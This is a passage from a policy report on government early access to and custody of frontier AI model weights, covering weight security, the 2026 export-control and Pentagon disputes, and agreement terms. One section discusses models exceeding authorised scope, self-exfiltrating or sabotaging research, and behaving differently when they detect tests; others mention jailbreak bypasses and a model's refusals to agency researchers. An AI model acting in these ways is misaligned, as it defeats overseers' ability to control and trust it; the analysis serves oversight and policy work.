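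Access logs can record each time someone reads the weights or requests the key that decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key system offline until the laboratory needs it. A log helps only if it covers every route to the weights and nobody can edit it. An administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the log entry, which is why RAND's SL4 protects the logs in hardware.

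Attestation can also control access to the key that decrypts the weights. The key system releases the key only after the machine has attested that it is running the approved program, which then decrypts the weights in protected memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a developer could use this method to run a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer.

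This works best against a dishonest administrator with no special equipment. It is less reliable if the laboratory or its government wants the weights, because they have physical possession of the machine and can take as long as they like. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers' commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than those in Venado, the protection of the AI processor's memory depends partly on the ordinary processor beside it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that current protected environments may be insufficient for highly sensitive national security sites.

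A developer can also send its own security-cleared staff to the laboratory. They can watch the installation, check the hash and ask about any unexplained gap in the log. They can also see whether the laboratory's practice matches its promises, which no file can show. But they see only what the laboratory lets them see, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their employer what they found. At Los Alamos, OpenAI promised that its cleared researchers would give safety advice, which is different from inspecting the machine.

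The table compares what each method can establish.

| Method | What a good result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two weights files are identical | Whether other copies exist, which file is in use and how the model behaves |
| Access log | Who used the weights by the recorded routes | Whether someone used another route or altered the log |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine machine loaded the approved program | Whether the program has flaws and whether someone attacked the hardware |
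| Cleared staff on site | What they saw and tested during their visit | What happened out of their sight, and what they may report |

Combining these methods closes some of the gaps. The developer and the laboratory could each hold part of the key, so that neither can load the model alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting keys this way for sensitive operations within a single organisation, and the two sides could adapt the method. It would be inconvenient, because restarting the model in the middle of the night would need someone from each side. A split key would show that both sides agreed each time the stored copy was loaded, but not what happened to the weights afterwards.

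### When the model is unfinished

Early access adds a risk that security cannot remove, because the model itself may be faulty. A developer tests a model throughout its development, so the earlier a government body receives a version, the less anyone knows about it. That version may have a fault that the developer would later have fixed, or that would have led the developer to cancel the release.

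In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. A model that exceeds its scope might attack a computer that the user never mentioned.

There is no public evidence that a laboratory received GPT-6.1 Astra's weights. But if one had taken custody of them in August, OpenAI's decision in September would not have switched off the laboratory's copy. OpenAI would have had to warn the laboratory, which would have had to decide whether to stop using the model. Under ordinary early access, OpenAI could have cut the laboratory off itself. This is a strong reason for developers to keep unfinished models on their own servers unless the test requires secrecy.

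The danger also depends on what the laboratory connects the model to. A scientist can ignore a bad answer from a faulty model that only answers questions, but a faulty model that can run programs on the laboratory's network may act before anyone notices. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of a facility as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

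Testing may miss these faults if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It might recognise a practice network by the invented company names or the lack of ordinary traffic. A model that has learned to follow rules more carefully in such settings could pass the test and then break the same rules in real work. OpenAI's internal tests found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, so bad behaviour does sometimes appear in tests, but the tests cannot show how many faults they missed.

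Testers can make their exercises more realistic, for example by using copies of real files and leaving out phrases that appear in published tests. A laboratory that already uses a model for research can also compare records of the model's behavior in ordinary work and in tests. If the model stays within its instructions in the practice network but opens files it doesn't need during a materials project, the comparison would show behavior that the tests alone would have missed.

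## Does early access expose a developer to government pressure?

It can. In June 2026, American officials who had previewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 asked the company to limit who could use it at first, and OpenAI agreed. Two harsher government disputes with Anthropic that year had other main causes. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after outside researchers got around the safeguards of one that was already public. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company limited what the military could do with Claude.

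### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic. He ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

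Lutnick relied on export-control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the US as an export. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reported from a congressional hearing that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the move the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

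The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

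They also disagree about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code to exploit one of them, which Anthropic said every model it tested could do. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, on the examples in Amazon's report, so they do not show whether the same method could have produced something worse.

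### What government testers had seen before release

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic did not name the US agency, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the company had a partnership with CAISI for testing before release.

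There is no public evidence that these tests led to the directive. The known trigger was Amazon's discovery, which came after the release and could have happened even if Anthropic had refused all government testing. Anthropic says CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so in early June, Lutnick issued the directive despite CAISI's testing.

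Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He did not say when CAISI had assessed the model, so its work before release may have informed the decision.

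Anthropic had also told officials who would get its models, which probably contributed to the dispute. According to a Washington Post report described in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Glasswing. It then disclosed that about 50 others already had access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China.

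WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) identified the company as SK Telecom and reported that Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the White House asked. WIRED's sources said officials did not threaten export controls at that point, which is compatible with the Post's report that officials had considered them (Financial News, 2026). The Post relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

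Export controls make more sense as a response to worries about China than to worries about the bypass. Requiring foreigners to get a licence would not stop an American criminal from using Amazon's method, but it could keep the model away from a foreign company with ties to Beijing.

On 26 June the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

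Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

In response to government pressure, Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to future models that are especially important for national security, and to provide staff to help with the tests.

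### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the White House what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, then asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June.

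The officials used no legal power. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it proposed names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI presented the staggered rollout as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

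A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Officials wanted the model limited even though OpenAI had rated it below "critical", its highest level of danger, for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that it would release the model publicly that Thursday. A White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

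The official was right about the law: Executive Order 14409 makes testing voluntary, and nobody has identified a legal order that OpenAI would have broken by launching the model widely on 26 June. But according to Axios' source, Lutnick had told Altman two days earlier that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Less than two weeks before that conversation, Lutnick had shut down a product from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. OpenAI had reason to expect that refusing might bring a similar letter, though the same source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before that shutdown.

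### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

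After the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on 3 March. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

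Hegseth had applied the label under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down the label under one law, known as section 3252, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that law by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

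The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court accepted this concern and held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm (the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent. At a hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

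Another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after delivery. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, a government that holds a model's weights would still face the risk, because the developer trained the model.

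On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December 2026, so the label remained in force.

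The two sides still describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He is describing a much wider restriction than a ban on the two uses over which the talks failed.

### Whether early access caused the pressure

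The table compares what officials had received early in each dispute with what set off the pressure.

| Dispute | What officials had received early | What set off the pressure | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access to test the safeguards, and a list of planned partners | A bypass found after release, and probably fears about China | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | A preview of the model and the plans for its release | The model's hacking ability | None; officials made a request |
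| Military use of Claude | Nothing known to be relevant | Anthropic's limits on use | Procurement law |

The GPT-5.6 case is the best evidence that early access causes pressure. Officials saw what the model could do while OpenAI could still change its plans, and they asked for a limit. Without a preview, they would probably have learned of the model's abilities on launch day, when objecting would have meant asking OpenAI to take a product away from customers.

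Early access may also restrict how a developer uses its own model. Under the White House's unpublished testing framework, a developer would reportedly have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access during the review (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A company that uses its newest model to write software could lose weeks of that work.

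However, the government's powers do not depend on early access. Lutnick could have sent his letter to a company that had never let CAISI test anything, and Hegseth could have excluded any supplier whose terms he disliked. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits because it was a customer negotiating a contract. Claude's refusals at one agency became evidence against the company, but they happened while the government was using the model. There is no sign that the model was unreleased.

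Early testing may even prevent abrupt orders. OpenAI's customers had to wait until July for GPT-5.6, but unlike Fable 5's users, they did not lose a model they had already built into their products. Officials also saw Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber and OpenAI's Astra before release, and neither model appears to have been subject to an order like Lutnick's. These cases are weak evidence because Anthropic had also allowed testing before release and still received the letter.

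A better test would compare similar models with and without early access. Every American developer known to have trained a model with hacking abilities close to Mythos's has shown it to the government, so there is no comparison group.

### The security case for acting

A government may have good reason to act before it can publish its evidence. If a hostile state gets a model that finds unknown software vulnerabilities, it can exploit them before anyone fixes them, and withdrawing the model later does not undo the break-ins. The state could also train its own model on the first model's answers, a risk that Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raised.

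Officials had some evidence of how dangerous such models can be. Senator Warner recounted a general's claim that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. The claim is second-hand, and the NSA has issued no official statement about it, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. But Anthropic had also said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said in Kahn's article that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect the government to believe it.

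Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and says the June directive had neither. This is a reasonable objection to how Lutnick acted, since his letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is weaker as an objection to acting quickly, because a full public process could take longer than an attacker would need.

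The Pentagon's argument is also partly sound. A commander cannot rely on software that may refuse an instruction during an operation, and a customer is free to buy from someone else. But the label also stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The department had also demanded that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. In a court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards, since any that the Pentagon disliked could lead to the same label (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

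### When the tester is also a customer and a regulator

Within four months, Anthropic faced penalties from two government departments over what its models would refuse. The Pentagon, a customer, wanted Claude to follow every lawful instruction, while the Commerce Department, a regulator, wanted Fable 5 to refuse more requests. The departments were concerned with different uses, so a developer could in principle satisfy both with separate versions. But it cannot assume that a safeguard valued by one part of the government will count in its favour with another.

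The roles are closest in the Commerce Department, where Lutnick oversees both CAISI and the export-control bureau. CAISI needs developers to hand over versions without safeguards and to be frank about where they expect the model to fail. The bureau could use the same information to decide that a model needs a licence. Neither Kessler nor Anthropic mentioned any rule that would keep CAISI's findings from the bureau.

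A developer that fears government pressure may share less with testers. It could wait until the model is nearly finished before giving access, or answer only the questions testers ask. Suppose its engineers discover a weakness a week before launch. They have good reason to tell CAISI if doing so would get them help fixing it. But if disclosure might lead to a licence requirement, the company's lawyers may want to settle the matter internally first, and the testers would lose the information they most need.

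Sharing findings within the department also has advantages, because export officials who cannot consult CAISI might rely on a competitor's warning instead. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concerns about Fable 5 with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. An independent check by CAISI could have quickly shown whether other public models could do the same things.

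Some members of Congress objected to the lack of general rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies. Responding to a similar concern, Kessler said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

### The cost of refusing access

The executive order has no penalty for a developer that refuses testing, but Kessler made clear that refusal could still have consequences. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of models whose developers ignore the order's process. A developer that believes him will treat the voluntary process as nearly mandatory.

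Refusing Britain appears to have much milder consequences. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the reported consequence was concern within the British government (Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Britain cannot use American export law against an American company. Anthropic also may not have made the decision alone, because the White House was asking that autumn for American reviews to come first.

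Roytburg and Nolan quote critics who see the American approach as an unofficial licensing system. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said it has "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". If officials quietly ask a company to delay, it may have no written decision to challenge. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because Hegseth had issued a formal determination under a named law, whereas OpenAI had only received a request, which it had accepted.

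### Developers outside the process

Smaller developers, by contrast, may not know whether the White House framework covers their models or how to ask for a review. The rules are unpublished, and companies that missed the August briefing cannot read them. Only a handful of companies attended, a source told Nolan.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, so the companies that release them avoid the review and its restrictions, which may help them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. Developers that want a review are unsure whether they can submit an open-weight model.

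A small developer would also find a sudden order harder to survive. Anthropic could keep selling its older models while Fable 5 was offline, send senior technical staff to Washington and hold virtual meetings with officials every day. A start-up with one product and enough money for a few months might have to close before it could negotiate the order's withdrawal. A small developer would therefore gain more than a large one from knowing in advance what officials consider dangerous.

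Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier models to a civilian agency whose work the public could examine. Published criteria would let a small company check its model before launch, even if the test questions stayed secret.

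## What do the agreements say, and can they be enforced?

Most of the known agreements are memoranda that probably neither side could enforce in court. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or a purchase contract creates legally binding duties. The terms on which Los Alamos holds o3's weights do not appear to be public. If a government body breaks a binding promise, the developer can usually claim compensation. The developer is much less likely to get a court order stopping the body from using the model, and such an order could not undo a leak of the weights.

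### The three legal forms

A memorandum of understanding records what two sides intend to do together. Whether it is binding depends on its wording, not just its title. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic in April is "not intended to have legal effect". If either side stops cooperating, the other can complain or withdraw its own help, but it cannot enforce the memorandum in court.

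Britain's memoranda with developers leave any separate binding agreements in force, so a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement could be sued for leaking a developer's secrets.

A CRADA is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party, often a company. Its rules are in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a. Either side can contribute staff, equipment, facilities or intellectual property. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. The work must be specified research that fits the laboratory's mission, so a CRADA would suit a project on the ageing of plutonium better than a general subscription for all staff.

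When a private operator runs the laboratory, it must send each proposed CRADA to the agency that hired it. The agency has 30 days to approve the agreement, request changes or reject it, though it can waive this review. It must keep a record of every CRADA, but section 3710a does not require it to publish the agreements.

Under a procurement contract, the government buys a product or service, such as a year's use of a model. The contract usually includes a licence, the developer's permission to use the model on certain conditions. A licence can also be part of a CRADA or a separate document. It matters most under weight custody, because the laboratory needs permission to copy the weights, which it does whenever it installs them or backs them up.

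The developer also has to know who is making the promises. If Triad, the company that operates Los Alamos, signed on the laboratory's behalf, OpenAI might have to bring a contract claim against Triad instead of the government.

### Which form each arrangement takes

| Arrangement | Legal form | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic | Memoranda from 2024, since updated | None known |
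| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | "Agreements"; exact form not specified | None known |
| British government with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Memoranda, not legally binding | Yes, though not of any separate testing agreements |
| Energy Department with 24 organisations | Memoranda | None known |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Not disclosed | None known |
| Reviews under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework; any individual agreements not disclosed | The order only |

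A CRADA would fit the Venado deployment if OpenAI supplied the weights and staff time in return for the laboratory's expertise. If the laboratory paid for o3, it probably did so under a procurement contract.

The form of CAISI's newer agreements is also uncertain. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), NIST described the first two as memoranda that established a framework for cooperation, but it did not specify the form of the three it announced in May 2026. Those three could be CRADAs, because section 3710a also covers government-run laboratories. Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI could enforce a promise of early access or whether a developer could enforce a promise of secrecy.

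The Energy Department's memoranda may differ from one company to another. The chief executive of Radical AI, a New York company that signed one, said the company "went back and forth" with the department to customise the text, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. So OpenAI's description of its own memorandum is not reliable evidence of what Anthropic or xAI agreed to.

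The executive order leaves much to negotiation. The law firm WilmerHale expects developers to have to negotiate carefully over trade secrets, weights and who receives the model (*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*). The White House framework might settle some of this, but officials had not published it by mid-October 2026. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks whether it lets a developer share the same model with foreign governments.

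### What the British memoranda promise

The British agreements are public but contain very little about testing. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and DSIT undertake to continue their research on AI capabilities and risks through UK AISI. Under DSIT's more tentative *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.

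Google DeepMind went furthest, agreeing to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The memorandum lasts 36 months, so it should run until about December 2028. It does not specify whether access comes before release, how long a test lasts or whether the institute gets a version with weakened safeguards. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), published the same day, announces a memorandum on safety research, which may be a separate, more detailed document.

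Anthropic's refusal to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release did not break its published memorandum, which does not promise access. Google DeepMind would find a similar refusal harder to explain, but the British government could not sue over it, because DeepMind's memorandum is not legally binding either.

The public also cannot check whether developers keep these promises. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to the parliamentary records in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

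### The terms an agreement has to settle

Since most of the texts are unpublished, the table compares what each term would have to do under the two kinds of access.

| Term | Early access on the developer's servers | Weight custody |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer can compare the queries with the agreed purpose | The developer depends on the laboratory's reports or its own cleared staff |
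| Permitted users | The developer issues accounts and can close them | The laboratory decides who logs in, so the agreement should name any contractors or other laboratories |
| Confidentiality | Both sides protect test questions, findings and release plans | The laboratory must also protect the weights for as long as any copy exists |
| Fine-tuning | The developer does it or controls the tools | The laboratory can do it unaided, so the agreement has to settle whether it may and who owns the altered version |
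| Ownership of results | Mostly concerns test reports | Also concerns discoveries, some of them classified |
| Publication | The developer wants time to repair faults first | The government must also remove secrets, and the developer may want to check for details of the model's design |
| Logging | Testers may ask the developer not to keep their queries | Only the laboratory has the log, so the developer needs a right to inspect it |
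| Updates | Testers need a warning before the developer replaces the model | The laboratory needs a promise of new versions and may want to keep the old one |
| Return or deletion | Each side deletes the other's documents | The laboratory must find and erase every copy, including backups and fine-tuned versions |
| Ending the agreement | The developer closes the accounts | The laboratory loses its permission, but its copy still works |

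In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause that shows how the government might write some of these terms. In the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor is the company that sells the AI service, whether or not it also developed it. Before replacing a model, the contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the new version alongside the old one, for 30 days if the change was major or 15 if it was minor. The agency could use that time to repeat important calculations on both versions.

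The draft also strictly limits what the contractor can see. Its staff could read the government's queries and the model's answers only when necessary to provide the service or deal with an incident, and they would have to log and justify each instance. The government could run its own tests on the model at any time without showing the contractor the questions. These terms would protect a physicist's secrets, but they would also make it harder for the developer to spot misuse or learn from mistakes.

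Under the draft, the contractor would have to delete the government's data when the contract ended and certify in writing that it had done so. The draft does not require the government to delete the model's weights, presumably because GSA expected the contractor to keep them. An agreement that gave the government custody of the weights would need that requirement. A laboratory is unlikely to return a drive from a classified machine, so it would probably have to destroy the drive while the developer's cleared staff watched.

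GSA's revised draft AI contract clause of June 2026 would not require contractors to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets in ordinary purchases, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency that wanted the weights would have to negotiate for them separately.

### Who owns a fine-tuned model?

If a laboratory fine-tunes a commercial model on classified reports, neither side can safely give the resulting weights to the other. The weights still contain most of what the developer paid to train, and they may also contain classified information from the reports.

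The Energy Department laboratories' standard contracts predate this problem. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *FIRST Full Model CRADA* (2019) defines proprietary information as information that embodies trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and that a party developed at private expense outside the project and marked as proprietary. A developer's original weights would qualify if the developer marked them. Berkeley Lab's *LBNL Model CRADA* (2018) defines "generated information" as whatever the project produces. A fine-tuned model seems to fit both definitions, because the project produced it but it still contains the developer's trade secrets.

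The question matters more if the agreement treats a fine-tuned model as software. One CRADA clause requires the parties to send the source code and working version of any software they produce to an Energy Department software centre. Law Insider's *Common use of Computer Software Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract terms, includes the clause but does not identify the original agreement. A developer could prevent a dispute over whether such a clause covers its model by listing the original and altered weights separately in the agreement, with rules for who may hold, copy and use each.

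GSA's March draft divides ownership more clearly. The government would own any version that a contractor fine-tuned for it. The contractor would keep the original model but could not use the fine-tuned version for anyone else. The government's licence to use the underlying system would last only as long as the contract, so an agency might own a fine-tuned model that it no longer had permission to run.

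### Who owns the discoveries?

Under a CRADA, a developer could gain rights to discoveries that scientists make with its model. Section 3710a requires the laboratory to offer the developer the option of an exclusive licence to any invention that laboratory staff help make under the agreement. The licence covers a field of use that the two sides negotiate in advance. The government keeps the right to use the invention, and in exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need, it can require the developer to license the invention to others.

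Suppose a laboratory chemist uses a model to find a less toxic explosive. If she works under a CRADA on new explosives, the model's developer may have an option to license her invention for mining. The developer would have no such option if the laboratory had bought access under terms like GSA's March draft, which would give the government ownership of the model's answers. A laboratory that wants a model for all kinds of research therefore has good reason to buy access or to keep the CRADA's subject narrow.

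The company normally keeps any invention that only its own employees make, but the government usually gets a free licence to use it.

A CRADA can also keep test results private. If the results would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the company, the agency can protect them from public-records requests for up to five years. In 2021 Congress allowed up to 30 years for subjects, including nuclear technology, that may need longer to reach the market. Five years would usually be enough to keep a weakness in a model's safeguards private until the developer had replaced the model. The protection is optional, though, so a developer should have it written into the agreement.

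### Usage policies in government hands

A usage policy is a developer's list of what people may do with its models. When a government body holds the weights, the developer can neither watch for banned uses nor cut off service. It can then enforce the policy only if the two sides have made it part of a binding agreement and the developer finds out about a breach.

Developers sometimes relax their policies for government customers. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious hacking, though its terms may have changed since. A ban on designing weapons would be hard to apply at a laboratory like Los Alamos, where a scientist might use the same calculation to check an old weapon or to improve a new one.

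The government has tried to go much further. GSA's March draft of a contract clause would have given it an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and would have overridden any conflicting policy of the contractor or developer. The draft came amid the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

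Under a clause that permits any lawful use, a developer could not object to a use merely because its own policy banned it. It would have to argue that the use was illegal, often without knowing the facts. If Congress or the president later permitted more kinds of surveillance, the contract would allow them without being amended. The argument for the clause is that elected officials and courts, who answer to the public, should decide what the government may do with a tool it has bought. But a new model may make possible something the law does not yet address, and a developer's own rules can cover it in the meantime.

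The March draft also banned refusals based on the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but it did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. For example, a developer would probably have had to switch off a server filter that blocked questions about explosives. If the model had instead learned in training to refuse those questions, its refusals might have broken the rule, but the developer would not have had to retrain it.

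GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June after industry objected, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Under the revised clause, the government could use a model only for the work defined in the contract, and only with the features the developer sells commercially. The clause is still a proposal, and was open for public comment until early August. If adopted, it might not affect CRADAs or agencies that buy models without GSA's help.

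When a laboratory holds a model's weights, a list of permitted projects would be easier to enforce than a general usage policy. The laboratory could agree to run the model only for, say, research on plutonium and fusion, and to ask the developer before adding a subject. The laboratory's security staff could then check the logs against the list without interpreting a policy that the developer wrote for the public. Each year, the developer's employees with security clearances could inspect a sample of the projects and tell the company only whether the laboratory had kept to the list, which would reveal less than sharing the queries.

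The developer's strongest practical sanction is to withhold the next model. A laboratory with an ageing copy of o3 would probably want the newer model. The developer can use this sanction even under a memorandum, because it does not need a court to withhold something it never promised. But the laboratory could still use its old copy, and officials could respond with the kinds of pressure they used in 2026.

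### What a developer can do after a breach

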